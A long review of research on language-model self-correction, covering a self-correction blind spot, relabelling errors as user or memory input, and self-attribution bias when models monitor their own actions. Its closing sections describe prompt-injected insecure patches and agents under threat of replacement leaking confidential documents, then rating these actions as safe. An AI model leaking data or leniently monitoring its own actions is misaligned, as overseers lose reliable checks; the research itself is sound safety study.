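Reasoning models often write words like "Wait" without help. After a planted error on GSM8K-SC, QwQ-32B began with "Wait" in 72.5% of cases. DeepSeek-R1 most often began with "But", or with "No" on the trivial questions. Tsui found that reasoning models had small and sometimes negative blind spots.

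The four Qwen3 models can each run with or without reasoning. With reasoning off, Qwen3-32B corrected 4.5% of its own errors, averaged over the three datasets. This rose to 79.3% when "Wait" was added with reasoning still off, and to 89.4% with reasoning on. Qwen3-14B went from 11.7% to 86.8% with "Wait" and 84.3% with reasoning. Each model's weights were the same in every condition, so the large gap in direct answering reflects how the model is run rather than what it has learned about arithmetic.

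Tsui suggests that reasoning models do better on ordinary benchmarks partly because they correct mistakes as they work. The experiment can't show how much of the improvement this explains, because every reply in it begins with a serious mistake. Correction can therefore help far more than it would in normal work, where a reasoning model may also do better by planning better and making fewer mistakes.

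### The training-data explanation

Tsui traces the blind spot to the examples that developers use to fine-tune models. People who write or rate these examples prefer polished, error-free answers, so the examples rarely show a mistake followed by a correction. Datasets written by models have the same gap because those models learned from human examples and preferences. By contrast, reinforcement learning that rewards only the final answer lets a model make mistakes and then correct them.

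Correction words ("Wait", "But", "However", "No", "Hold on", "Alternatively" and "Hmm") were counted in eight training sets. In the five sets for ordinary chat models, the median example contained none, and even the 95th percentile was only one. The median was 30 in Mixture-of-Thoughts and 170 in OpenThoughts3, both collections of reasoning models' work. In their replies, the models used 179.5% more correction words in response to external errors than to their own on GSM8K-SC, and 73.6% more on PRM800K-SC.

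The counts are only suggestive. Words such as "But" and "No" have many uses besides correction, and reasoning traces would contain more of them anyway because they are much longer than chat answers. The counts also don't explain why models treat the two positions differently, because if these words are rare across the training examples, they are also rare in answers that correct a user. A fuller explanation might be that ordinary examples teach a model to respond well to whatever the user has written, which helps it correct the user's errors, but also to stop once an answer is complete, which makes it less likely to correct its own.

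The fine-tuning experiment is stronger evidence. Tsui trained Llama 3.1 8B on two passes through 5,306 short traces from Mixture-of-Thoughts, using LoRA, a method that adjusts only a small set of added weights. The blind spot fell by 76.0% on average. The model became much better at correcting mathematical errors even though more than 98% of the traces were not about mathematics, so it is unlikely that it had simply learned more mathematics.

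| Dataset | External error, before | External error, after | Own error, before | Own error, after | Blind spot, before | Blind spot, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SCLI5 | 79.7% | 67.8% | 13.6% | 61.9% | 83% | 9% |
| GSM8K-SC | 65.2% | 55.6% | 1.9% | 36.3% | 97% | 35% |
| PRM800K-SC | 18.1% | 29.5% | 2.0% | 23.2% | 89% | 21% |

On two of the datasets, the fine-tuned model did worse on external errors than before, which would shrink the measured blind spot even if self-correction had not improved. This accounts for only a small part of the change. If external success on GSM8K-SC had stayed at 65.2%, the blind spot would still have fallen from 97% to 44%. The drop in external success is nonetheless a drawback that the blind-spot figure does not show.

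It is harder to say which property of the traces produced the improvement, because they differ from ordinary chat examples in length and style as well as in how often they correct a mistake. Tsui also fine-tuned the model on only part of the same data, and concludes that the correction content accounts for a large share of the reduction. The remaining solutions still included passages that rule out wrong options in multiple-choice questions, which is similar to trying an answer and correcting it.

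DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, two Llama models that DeepSeek fine-tuned on about 600,000 reasoning traces containing corrections, provide similar evidence. Their blind spots were on average 84.1% smaller than those of the ordinary Llama models Tsui compared them with. The 70B model had a slightly negative blind spot on GSM8K-SC, with 91.6% success on own errors and 88.9% on external ones. The 8B model still had a 49% blind spot on the trivial questions but almost none on the hardest dataset. Training on this scale changes a model in many ways, so these results are weaker evidence about correction in particular.

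*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* seems to contradict the training-data explanation. Researchers inserted artificial errors into chains of reasoning and trained models to recognise and correct them, masking the errors so that the models would not learn to write them. This training did not teach the models to correct themselves. Even when a model caught its own error, it often repeated the original mistake in the correction.

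The two results are compatible because the tests were different. Tsui tested the fine-tuned model on planted errors, not its own. The other study found that the change from artificial errors to the model's own weakened its correction skills. Training examples may therefore teach a model to react to a visible mistake in its reply without making it much better at correcting its own mistakes. Tsui also trained on the work of reasoning models, while the other study used errors inserted by a program. Real mistakes with real corrections may teach more, but neither experiment tests this directly.

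### The conversational-role direction

Tsui then looked for the role's effect inside two of the models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. A language model processes each token in a series of layers, and its internal state after each layer is a long list of numbers. This list can be treated as a point in a high-dimensional space, so the difference between two states is a direction in that space.

To extract the direction, Tsui showed the model each problem in both conditions and recorded its internal state at the last token of the error. The text up to that token was the same apart from the role markers. Tsui subtracted the external state from the own-error state and averaged the result over the problems:

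d = average of (state for own error − state for external error).

Averaging across problems removes most of what is specific to each one and leaves the shared effect of changing the role. Tsui calls the result the *conversational-role direction*. Directions from different datasets were significantly more similar than chance from the middle layers onward in both models. The difference between roles therefore does not depend much on whether the error is an off-by-one slip or a faulty proof.

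A consistent difference might still have no effect on what the model writes. To test this, Tsui used steering, changing the model's internal state while it processed an error in its own reply. At layer 13, and only at the last token of the error, Tsui subtracted a multiple of *d*. This moves the state towards the one that the same error would produce in a user's message, without changing the text. As controls, Tsui moved the state in the opposite direction, and by the same distance in a random direction. *d* came from GSM8K-SC for all tests, including those on the other two datasets. The table shows the share of right answers when the multiple was 3.

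| Model and dataset | Own error, unsteered | Steered towards external | Random direction | Opposite direction | External error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, SCLI5 | 13.6% | 48.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 79.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, GSM8K-SC | 1.9% | 25.8% | 1.9% | 0.0% | 65.2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, PRM800K-SC | 2.0% | 13.4% | 2.2% | 0.7% | 18.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, SCLI5 | 55.9% | 63.3% | 59.8% | 64.3% | 68.2% |
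| Qwen2.5 7B, GSM8K-SC | 19.0% | 31.4% | 19.1% | 16.3% | 89.5% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, PRM800K-SC | 14.1% | 20.5% | 14.5% | 10.0% | 57.6% |

Steering raised success significantly above the random control in five of the six rows. The exception is Qwen on the trivial questions, where the gap was already small and steering in the opposite direction worked just as well. In the other five rows, steering closed between 15% and 71% of the gap between own and external errors, with a larger effect in Llama than in Qwen. The direction is one cause of the blind spot in these two models, but steering at this strength leaves much of the gap, particularly in Qwen.

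Stronger steering, with a multiple of 5, raised Qwen's success on GSM8K-SC to 60.8% but lowered Llama's on the trivial questions from 48.6% to 27.3%. At this strength, Llama occasionally wrote the marker that opens an assistant message before correcting the error, as if the preceding text had been a user's message.

This behaviour is a clue to what the direction represents. In the external condition, the model is about to begin a new reply, while in the own-error condition it is at the end of a reply that already contains an answer. Steering may therefore signal to the model whose text it has read, move it towards the state it is in at the start of a new reply, or both. The design can't separate these effects, because role and position always change together. The results also don't show that other models have such a direction. Tsui tested only two models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and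 the assistant role did not stand out clearly in nearly half of the models that Li, Li and colleagues examined.

"Wait" seems to work differently from steering. Tsui measured how far adding the word moved the internal state along the conversational-role direction, in the same units as the steering. At layer 13, the average shift towards the external state was 0.09 for Llama and 0.01 for Qwen, while steering needed a multiple of about 3. "Wait" therefore helps without making the model's state look as if the error had come from the user. Tsui suggests that the model instead draws on its early training on large amounts of text, where such words often come before a second look, but has not tested this. The measurement covers only one layer, so "Wait" and steering could still have similar effects in later layers.

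### Mistakes the models made themselves

All the results above concern errors that the tested models had not made. Tsui also tested three small models on their own mistakes, taking wrong answers they had given from two existing collections, ProcessBench and RewardBench 2, and showing each model its own in a user's message.

| Model | Source of the mistakes | Mistakes | Right answer when shown externally |
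|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 7B | ProcessBench, maths | 198 | 6.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ProcessBench, maths | 172 | 6.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ProcessBench, maths | 274 | 9.9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | RewardBench 2, facts | 76 | 5.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2, facts | 130 | 10.8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | RewardBench 2, maths | 138 | 4.3% |

The blind-spot formula isn't useful here because Tsui selected answers that the model had left uncorrected. The model's success rate at correcting its own errors is therefore zero by construction, and the formula gives a blind spot of 100% for any model that corrects even one of its mistakes in the external condition.

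These small models rarely corrected their own real mistakes, even when the mistakes were presented as external. Qwen2.5 7B corrected 89.5% of the external errors in GSM8K-SC, but only 6.4% of its own mathematical mistakes in the same position. Part of the difference comes from harder problems, since the rates rise to between 10.5% and 12.5% without the two sets of olympiad-level questions in ProcessBench. The rest is consistent with the selection problem.

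Tsui reads the 4.3% to 10.8% as a lower bound on the share of mistakes that the models had the knowledge to catch. A model might have the knowledge and still fail to use it in the external condition, so the true share could be higher. However, the range doesn't isolate the effect of the role. The test begins with problems that a model got wrong once, and a second attempt will get some of them right even if the model never notices the mistake, as happened with Li's older chat models. Having each model answer the bare question again would show how many corrections a fresh attempt produces. Without that comparison, the share of real mistakes that a model leaves uncorrected because they are in its own reply could be smaller than 4%.

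### Why 64.5% is not an error rate

The headline figure of 64.5% is the relative fall between two conditions, averaged with equal weight over 14 models and three datasets, not the share of their own errors that models miss. On GSM8K-SC, for example, the models failed to correct 82% of their own errors and 12% of external errors. Tsui describes the size of the blind spot as "a property of the controlled design" and does not offer it as an estimate for deployed models.

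Several features of the design make the gap larger than it would be in ordinary use. The models can correct most of the planted errors, which is not true of their real mistakes. The prefilled text may also be something the model would hardly ever write, such as the claim that 1 + 1 is 3. Finally, neither condition of Self-Correction Bench includes a new message asking the model to review its answer, which a developer who wanted a review would normally send, as Huang and colleagues did. The blind spot could be much smaller with such a message.

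Tsui also reports no test in which the model's reply or the user's message held a correct solution, so the false alarm rate is unknown for both positions. Models may be better at telling correct answers from wrong ones in a user's message, or they may just be more willing to disagree with users than to revise their own replies. Of the 286 trivial questions, 142 ask for the larger or smaller of two numbers, and a model that always contradicted the given answer would get all of these right. On the longer problems, the model also has to produce the right answer, but it could do so by solving every problem again, whether or not the given solution was wrong.

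The missing test matters most for "Wait", because a developer who added it to every reply would add it to correct ones too. Suppose a model answers 950 of 1,000 questions correctly. If "Wait" raised the share of corrected mistakes by 61 points, as it did on GSM8K-SC, it would fix about 31 more of the 50 wrong answers, but overall accuracy would still fall if it made the model change more than about 3% of its right answers to wrong ones. If the gain on real mistakes were only 10 points, accuracy would fall if the model changed more than about 0.5%. The risk is plausible, given how much accuracy Llama 2 lost by reviewing its own answers in 2023.

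Tsui suggests that systems with several agents could avoid part of the blind spot by passing one model's output to another as outside input. The results support this for planted errors, since the models corrected far more of them when they appeared in the user's message. The support is weak for real mistakes, because the three small models rarely reached the right answer even when their mistakes were presented as outside input. The reviewing model still needs the knowledge to recognise the mistake.

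## Moving a wrong claim out of the model's reasoning

In Tsui's experiment, the role and the position of an error changed together. *The Self-Correction Illusion*, by three researchers at National Cheng Kung University, largely separates the two. The wrong claim always appears in the model's earlier reasoning, and a new message always asks the model to audit its work, so the model always starts a new reply. The researchers vary only whether a second copy of the claim appears before that request and, if it does, under which label.

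### Five versions of one prompt

The models write their working in marked blocks inside their own messages. After a model has worked on a problem, the researchers add one more block with a wrong intermediate result, such as 5 × 16 = 96. (The correct product is 80.) The prompt then continues in one of five ways:

- In the audit-only condition, a message asks the model to audit its reasoning, explicitly identify any intermediate result that looks wrong, and correct it before giving the final answer.
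- In the second condition, a user message reading "Wait, 5 × 16 = 96" comes before the same audit request.
- In the third, the user message reads only "5 × 16 = 96".
- In the fourth, the copy appears as the output of a calculator that the model has supposedly called.
- In the fifth, the copy appears in a system message, between tags that mark it as a memory entry.

The researchers copy the claim rather than move it, so the original stays in the reasoning throughout. A response succeeds only if it explicitly identifies 5 × 16 = 96 as wrong. A response that silently works out 80 and reaches the right final answer counts as a failure. Qwen2.5-72B judged the responses. A second model agreed with it on 92.5% of a sample of 200, and Qwen was more lenient in 14 of the 15 disagreements.

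The study covers 12 combinations of model and task, with 30 problems in each. The tasks are school maths, generated puzzles about the order of five things, and multiple-choice deduction puzzles. To select the problems, the researchers planted a wrong claim, let the model continue for two turns without asking it to check, and kept only the problems where it left the claim uncorrected. In the ordering puzzles, the claim puts two of the things the wrong way round, and in the deduction puzzles it asserts a wrong option. Because of this selection, the results describe what happens after a model has failed to correct the claim once, and they can't show how often models fail to do so.

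### How often models named the wrong claim

The table gives the share of problems where the model named the planted claim as wrong.

| Model and task | Audit only | User, with "Wait" | User | Tool result | Memory entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B, maths | 17% | 40% | 43% | 43% | 70% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, maths | 0% | 57% | 60% | 3% | 87% |
| gpt-oss-20B, maths | 77% | 83% | 93% | 80% | 93% |
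| GPT-4o, maths | 40% | 60% | 90% | 87% | 83% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, maths | 53% | 93% | 93% | 90% | 93% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, maths | 67% | 73% | 73% | 67% | 90% |
| Gemma 3 12B, maths | 30% | 93% | 97% | 30% | 97% |
| Phi-4 14B, maths | 20% | 87% | 93% | 93% | 100% |
| Qwen3-30B with reasoning, maths | 53% | 57% | 50% | 53% | 83% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 70% | 80% | 57% | 63% |
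| Llama 3.3 70B, ordering puzzles | 0% | 60% | 93% | 27% | 77% |
| Qwen2.5-72B, deduction puzzles | 67% | 77% | 73% | 83% | 80% |

At least one label produced a statistically significant gain in 10 of the 12 combinations, or in nine after correcting for the number of comparisons. In those 10, the best of the four labels added between 23 and 93 percentage points. A developer who had to choose one label in advance should expect a smaller gain. Averaged over all 12 combinations, the gain was 49 points for a memory entry, 43 for a plain user message and 24 for a tool result.

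The two exceptions, gpt-oss-20B on maths and Qwen2.5-72B on the deduction puzzles, started at 77% and 67% and had less room to improve. Asking for an audit, with no other help, was enough for some models to identify most of the claims they had left uncorrected, but it did not help others.

Some of the variation between labels comes from the chat templates. Gemma's template has no tool role and drops the tool message, so the model never received that copy. The template also turns system messages into user messages, so Gemma's rates for the plain user message and the memory entry are identical.

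Adding "Wait" to the user's message did not help. The average gain was 36 points with the word and 43 without it. The researchers conclude that the role is what matters and that "Wait" is incidental in Tsui's results too. But they did not test "Wait" in the model's own reply, where Tsui placed it and where it greatly increased correction without any change of role.

### How much of the gain comes from the role

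For Qwen2.5-72B on maths, the researchers tried several other ways of presenting the second copy.

| Second copy of the claim | Named as wrong |
|---|---|
| None (audit only) | 16.7% |
| Repeated inside the model's reasoning | 23.3% |
| In square brackets, no role label | 33.3% |
| After the word "NOTE", no role label | 36.7% |
| Between tags named "x", no role label | 40.0% |
| Plain user message | 43.3% |
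| System message, nonsense tag | 30.0% |
| System message, tag "note" | 50.0% |
| System message, tag "retrieved" | 63.3% |
| System message, tag "memory" | 70.0% |

Repeating the claim inside the reasoning hardly helped, even though the copy had the same wording as the memory entry and was as recent. Repetition and recency therefore cannot explain most of the gain.

The researchers attribute 17 to 23 points to marking the claim off from the surrounding text, and a further 30 points to the role. But the step from 40% to 70% changes both the role and the name of the tag. With a nonsense tag in the same system message, the rate was 30%, no better than with square brackets. With a plain user message, which changes the role without describing the source, the rate was 43.3%, one problem more than with the tags and no role. For this model on maths, describing the text as a memory seems to matter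 more than its place in the chat template. This is hard to reconcile with the paper's conclusion that the failure to self-correct is "a chat-template artifact". Roles may matter more on the ordering puzzles, where a plain user message raised the rate from 0% to 80% or 93%, but the study has no equivalent controls for those.

The researchers also argue that the copy doesn't work by hinting at where the mistake is, since the copy inside the reasoning should then have worked too. This doesn't follow, because a user who repeats one line of someone's working and then asks for an audit seems to be questioning that line, while a model that repeats itself does not. Square brackets may single out a claim more weakly, which would fit their smaller effect.

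### Addressability

The researchers' explanation is *addressability*. They propose that the model can check the claim but does not treat a line of its own reasoning as a separate object that it can name and reject. Once the same line appears in a user message or a memory entry, the model can answer it with a phrase such as "the memory says X; that is incorrect". They suggest that this limitation is a by-product of fine-tuning, which rewards models far more for responding to what users, systems and tools supply than for responding to their own reasoning. The model therefore has little practice in checking its own reasoning, so it solves the problem again.

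Tests of prompts that urge the model to doubt itself give this account some support. The researchers left the claim in Qwen's reasoning, added no copy, and replaced the audit request. When they warned the model that its previous thoughts might contain errors, the naming rate fell from 16.7% to 3.3%. When they warned that the intermediate arithmetic might be wrong, it fell to 0%. When they asked the model to restate and verify its intermediate results, the rate was 23.3%. With all three prompts, the model tended to recompute the answer correctly without mentioning the wrong line. If the memory label worked only by making the model more suspicious, these prompts should have helped as well.

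The wording of the prompts weakens this comparison. The standard audit request includes an instruction to identify wrong results explicitly, which is what the judge scores. The distrust prompts, as the paper gives them, have no such instruction. An alternative audit request to point out any wrong value "by name" doubled the audit-only rate to 33.3%. With that wording, the memory entry raised the rate only to 40%, a gain too small to be significant. Across the five audit wordings tested, the memory entry raised the average naming rate from 21% to 52%. The effect is therefore not confined to one phrasing, but the 70% came from the most favourable one. Models also seem to leave an error unnamed sometimes because they haven't been clearly asked to name it.

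The study also tested three published methods of self-correction: Self-Refine (the model criticises its answer and revises it), Reflexion (it reflects and tries again) and Chain-of-Verification (it writes questions about its own results and answers them separately). Self-Refine and Chain-of-Verification made Qwen2.5-72B and Llama 3.3 70B less likely to name the wrong claim than the audit request alone did. With Reflexion, Qwen named it 46.7% of the time and Llama 6.7%, against 80.0% and 86.7% with the memory entry in the same round of tests. However, these methods have to search the whole solution, while the memory entry contains the one line the researchers know is wrong.

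### Right answers without a named error

Naming the mistake turned out to be quite separate from solving the problem. The researchers scored two of the models on their final answers to the maths problems.

| Second copy | Qwen2.5-72B: named | Qwen2.5-72B: right final answer | Llama 3.3 70B: named | Llama 3.3 70B: right final answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (audit only) | 16.7% | 76.7% | 0.0% | 70.0% |
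| User, with "Wait" | 40.0% | 80.0% | 56.7% | 73.3% |
| User | 43.3% | 86.7% | 60.0% | 80.0% |
| Tool result | 43.3% | 76.7% | 3.3% | 86.7% |
| Memory entry | 70.0% | 80.0% | 86.7% | 56.7% |

With the audit request alone, Llama never named the wrong claim, yet it answered 70% of the problems correctly. None of the labels significantly changed either model's final accuracy, but a test with 30 problems could miss a fairly large change. With the memory entry, Llama's accuracy fell by 13.3 points, with a confidence interval from a 33-point fall to a 7-point rise. In that condition, Llama named the error on 26 problems but got 13 final answers wrong, so on at least nine it rejected the planted claim and still answered incorrectly. The researchers suggest that a model that commits to a replacement value sometimes picks another wrong one.

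Tsui scored final answers, and by that measure relabelling made little difference in this study. The study's large gains were in reporting mistakes, so they should not count as a replication of the blind spot. Reporting matters where other people or programs rely on the reasoning as a record, because a silent correction leaves the wrong line in place.

One further test did show a large effect on final answers. The researchers took problems that Qwen2.5-72B had solved correctly and added a wrong claim. The model adopted the claim in its final answer about 83% of the time when the claim was in its own reasoning, and at most 3.3% of the time when the claim was labeled as coming from an outside source. It is unclear why a wrong claim in the model's reasoning had such a large effect here when the same model answered 77% of the problems correctly in the main experiment. Part of the reason may be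 that the two tests selected their problems differently.

### Correct claims under the same labels

The researchers never relabelled a correct claim, so the false alarm rate is unknown. Without it, we can't tell whether the rise from 16.7% to 70% for Qwen2.5-72B reflects a gain in sensitivity. Suppose that the model, with only the audit request, wrongly objected to 2% of the correct claims in its reasoning (an invented figure). If it objected to 29% of correct claims when they came as memory entries, its sensitivity would be the same in both cases (d′ would be about 1.09).

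*The Self-Correction Illusion* acknowledges the gap and argues that false corrections are unlikely, because models adopted wrong claims from outside at most 3.3% of the time. But a model that rejected every outside claim, right or wrong, would also have a low adoption rate. There is some reason for concern, since Li, Li and colleagues tested 27 models in *How Large Language Models Balance Internal Knowledge with User and Document Assertions* and found that most could not reliably tell helpful outside assertions from harmful ones.

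False alarms would matter in practice because a developer doesn't know in advance which line is wrong. The researchers propose that a separate detector first flag suspicious lines, such as those where several attempts at the problem disagree, and that the software then relabel them. Finding the faulty step was the hard part for the models that Tyen and colleagues tested, and any detector will also flag some correct lines. If the detector were reliable, the developer could instead delete the line and let the model redo it, as in the repair test with PaLM 2, so relabelling would be useful mainly for recording the error.

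### Reasoning models and the search for a mechanism

Relabelling helps less with models that already check their work. DeepSeek-R1 named the planted claim in all 57 trials, whatever the label, and gpt-oss-20B reached 77% with the audit request alone. These results agree with the small blind spots that Tsui found in reasoning models. But training for reasoning does not guarantee that a model will check its work. Qwen3-30B with reasoning switched on named only 53% of the claims after the audit request, and of the four labels only the memory entry helped. All the models in the study date from 2025 or earlier, so there may now be many more models for which relabelling adds little.

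The researchers also looked for the effect inside Qwen2.5-72B. They averaged its final-layer state for each of the 30 maths problems in each condition, and trained a simple classifier on these averages to predict whether the model would name the error. The classifier was right 57.3% of the time, the same as always guessing "no". The labels shifted the internal state slightly, but the shift did not predict success. This is weak evidence against a mechanism, because averaging the final-layer state can easily hide one. Tsui's conversational-role direction, by contrast, came from single tokens in earlier layers.

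A second measurement was the probability that the reply's first word would express agreement, such as "Indeed". For Qwen, this was 0.226 with the memory entry and 0.001 with the audit request alone. Qwen would acknowledge the memory and then reject it. Llama, Phi-4 and Gemma did not share this pattern, although the label also helped them name the error. Addressability therefore still describes only how the models behave, and its internal cause is unknown.

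### Why models also trust users more than themselves

Another finding about roles seems to conflict with this result. According to *The Self-Correction Illusion*, Pan, Fan and colleagues found in *User-Assistant Bias in LLMs* (2026) that most instruction-tuned models trust the user's assertions over the assistant's when both concern the same thing. That would suggest that models object less to wrong claims in a user's message, but they objected far more often when the claims were relabelled as the user's.

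Pan and colleagues measured which of two sources a model agrees with, whereas in the relabelling experiment the model had a single claim to judge, was told to look for errors, and could work out the truth itself. Both results would follow if models respond more to what a user asserts than to what they have written themselves. A stronger response to the user's claim would produce more rejections when the model is checking that claim and has the means to do so, but more agreement when it has only the two assertions to go on.

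The request to check does seem to matter. *Pushback in a Haystack* (2026) compared prompts that ask a model to verify a false claim with prompts that mention the claim while asking for information. The models objected less when the prompt only mentioned the claim. They also objected less to claims attributed to a textbook than to claims attributed to a friend.

How a source is described can also matter more than whether it is the user. In *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026), the user and another source each endorsed a different wrong answer. Models that changed their answer usually sided with the source that the prompt presented as more trustworthy, often by a large margin. In a separate test, a user's wrong claim shifted answers by a similar amount whether the user or only a private grader would see them, so politeness towards the user is unlikely to be the main reason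 for the shift.

Scepticism towards outside claims is easy to remove. In *The Self-Correction Illusion*, one sentence telling Qwen2.5-72B to treat the memory as true and not verify it raised its adoption of wrong claims from 3.3% to 70%. On factual questions, even a short attribution can be enough. *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) added a note that "the verified source" gave a particular wrong answer, and seven of eight models abandoned between 45% and 88% of the trivia answers they had previously got right. Models may have resisted the arithmetic claims much more because they can recalculate 5 × 16, but have only their memory to set against a source on a question of fact.

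## Coding and computer-use agents rating their own actions

Tsui and *The Self-Correction Illusion* moved planted errors in maths and puzzles from one role to another, but neither tested correct work under the same labels. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) studied agents, models that act by writing code or operating a computer. They asked models to rate how correct or risky an action was, and on one task they could compare the ratings of both good and bad work with the truth. They call it *self-attribution bias* when a model rates an action as safer or more correct because the conversation presents it as its own.

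### One patch in three formats

Suppose an agent has to fix a bug in a program that compresses files. Its patch (a set of changes to the code) fixes the bug, but it also passes the name of each file directly to the operating system's command line. Anyone who can name a file can now hide a command in the name, and the computer will run it. This patch is invented, but insecure commands are one of the hazards in the study. The researchers used three formats to ask for a rating:

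- In the *same-turn* format, the user asks the model to write a patch and then rate it, so the patch and the rating are in one reply.
- In the *later-turn* format, the patch is in an earlier assistant message, and a new user message asks the model to rate "the above patch".
- In the *new-context* format, a new conversation starts with a user message that contains the patch, introduces it as a proposed patch, and asks for a rating.

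All three formats use the same rating scale. The new context is the baseline, and a model shows the bias if it rates the patch more favourably in either of the other two formats. Unlike Self-Correction Bench, all three explicitly ask for a judgement.

The researchers also varied who produced the action. In *on-policy* tests, the model rates something it generated. In *off-policy* tests, it rates fixed material from another model or a person. The researchers prefill this material into the assistant's message when they want it to look like the model's own.

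### The tasks and the models

In the code correctness task, models wrote patches for SWE-bench, a collection of real problems from open-source projects. The researchers chose problems that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that faulty patches would be common. Each project's own tests showed whether a patch worked, and the models rated its correctness on a ten-point scale.

The code risk task used the same kind of problem, but the researchers added comments that encouraged unsafe code and appeared to be from the project's maintainers. This is a *prompt injection*, an instruction hidden in material that the model reads. The researchers kept only the patches in which the model had followed the comment and created a vulnerability. They then asked the models to rate the security risk of these patches and judge whether the project should approve them.

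Two further tasks involved using a computer through text. One had 200 fixed scenarios, half of them phishing or scam emails and the rest including malware pop-ups and legitimate system notifications. The other placed the model in a company where it was under threat of replacement and could read email, send it, and forward confidential documents to outsiders. Simpler tests used multiple-choice questions and ethical dilemmas.

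The paper counts ten models but lists eleven: Claude 3.5 Haiku, Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4.1 from Anthropic, Gemma 3 27B and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google, and GPT-4o, three sizes of GPT-5 and two sizes of gpt-oss from OpenAI. All date from 2025 or earlier.

### How well the ratings separate good patches from bad ones

On the code correctness task, the researchers measured discrimination by AUROC, the chance that a working patch gets a higher rating than a faulty one.

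| Format | Own patches (on-policy) | Another model's patches (off-policy) |
|---|---|---|
| New context | 0.99 | – |
| Later turn | 0.92 | 0.99 |
| Same turn | 0.89 | 0.99 |

The model ranked the faulty patch first in about 1 of 100 pairs when it rated in a new context, and in 11 of 100 when it rated its patch in the same reply as it wrote it.

The paper is inconsistent about which model produced these figures. Its text identifies Claude Sonnet 4 as the monitor, the model that checks the actions. But according to the figure caption, GPT-5 wrote all the patches and rated them in the on-policy condition, while Claude Sonnet 4 rated the same patches in the off-policy condition. The caption is more specific, so the 0.89 and 0.92 probably belong to GPT-5. If so, the table's two columns compare different monitors, and the change of monitor could explain part of the difference between 0.89 and 0.99.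 Comparisons within the first column don't have this problem, because the same model rates its own patches and only the format changes.

A drop of 0.1 near the top of the AUROC scale can lead a monitor to approve many more faulty patches. Suppose that the ratings of working and faulty patches form bell curves of equal width, and that a developer sets the approval threshold so that the monitor rejects 5% of the working patches. With an AUROC of 0.99, the monitor would approve about 5% of the faulty patches. With 0.92 it would approve about 37%, and with 0.89 about 46%. The true figures depend on how the ratings are distributed.

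AUROC dropped because self-attribution raised the ratings of faulty patches more than those of working ones. If it had raised all ratings equally, AUROC would have stayed the same, and the developer could have compensated with a stricter threshold. Part of this difference may come from the scale, since a patch already rated 9 out of 10 can rise by only one point. Whatever the cause, the ratings are less useful for telling working patches from faulty ones.

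The 0.99 may not generalise, as other monitors may have been much less accurate whichever format was used. A reader commenting on the LessWrong post about *Self-Attribution Bias* pointed out that average correctness scores in the new context differed little between the models that wrote the patches, and that almost all the other models seemed to rate GPT-5's patches below those of the much smaller GPT-5-nano. GPT-5 presumably solves more of the problems, so monitors that separate working from faulty patches almost perfectly should have rated its patches higher. The reader wondered whether the problems were very easy or the ratings poor.

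### Insecure patches and leaked documents

In one setting, self-attribution made a monitor five times as likely to approve a patch that had followed a prompt injection. Increases from 2% to 10% and from 15% to 75% would both give this ratio, so the ratio alone doesn't show how often the monitor approved such patches. Every patch in this task was insecure, so the result also doesn't show whether the monitor became worse at recognising insecure code or just more willing to approve any code.

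Another possible cause in the same-turn format is that the planted comment is still in the model's context when it gives its rating. A comment that led the model to write insecure code might also lead it to rate that code as acceptable.

In the email task, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the disclosure of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a new context, but 0 when the disclosure was its own action. Such reversals were uncommon, but reversals in the other direction were five to ten times rarer. An earlier workshop paper, *Language Models Rate Their Own Actions As Safer* (2025), reports a milder case. After researchers forced models to click a phishing link, the models rated the click 20% less risky than when they judged it in isolation.

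Two features of the computer-use tests make these shifts harder to interpret. In the new context, the model rates an action that might be taken, while in the other formats it rates one already taken. A model could rate the two differently even if it treated its own actions and other people's alike. Khullar and colleagues also left out cases in which the model refused to accept that it had taken the harmful action or replaced it with a safer one. Because the model distanced itself from the action in those cases, leaving them out may make models look more lenient than they are.

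### Telling a model "you wrote this"

Models don't seem to favour an action simply because they are told it is theirs. Khullar and colleagues presented insecure patches in a new context and varied only the statement of authorship, telling the model that it had written the patch, that another model had, or nothing about who wrote it. For any one model, average risk ratings typically differed by no more than half a point on a ten-point scale across these conditions. The same patches got much lower risk ratings when they came from the model's own earlier turn.

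Explicit information about authorship had little effect, while the patch's place in the conversation had a large one. Telling the model that someone else wrote the patch may therefore not reduce the bias if the patch is still in the assistant's turn, although the experiment tested such statements only in a new context.

Other researchers have found a measurable effect of labels. For *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, Chae, Kim and colleagues (2026) had ten recent models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, choose 20 story elements from a list of 200. The models then scored one another's selections from 1 to 7 for qualities such as originality and coherence. Since the elements were prewritten sentences, no model's writing style could affect the scores. The researchers paired selections that a judge had rated about equally without a label, and described each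 one either as "your own selection" or as the work of "another language model".

All ten judges gave higher scores under the "own" label. The average was about 4.9 with that label and 4.5 with the other, and whether the label was true made almost no difference. The 0.4-point gap is 7% of the scale's range, while the half-point gap on the ten-point scale in *Self-Attribution Bias* is about 5%. The effects are therefore fairly similar in size, and the two studies differ mainly in what they compare them with. Labels may also influence ratings of story ideas, which have no correct answer, more than ratings of code security.

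*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) found that models ranked their own medical answers higher than outside judges did. Revealing which model wrote each answer reduced this bias by about 8%. The effect of labels therefore seems to depend on the task. The label, rather than the content, accounted for the leniency towards the story elements but explained little of the leniency towards insecure code or medical answers.

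### Why fixed examples overrate a self-monitor

Khullar and colleagues often found little or no self-attribution bias for patches that another model had written, even when they placed the patch in the monitor's own turn. They had every model rate every model's patches, and the largest increases occurred when models rated their own. Harmfulness ratings of code and short stories showed the same pattern.

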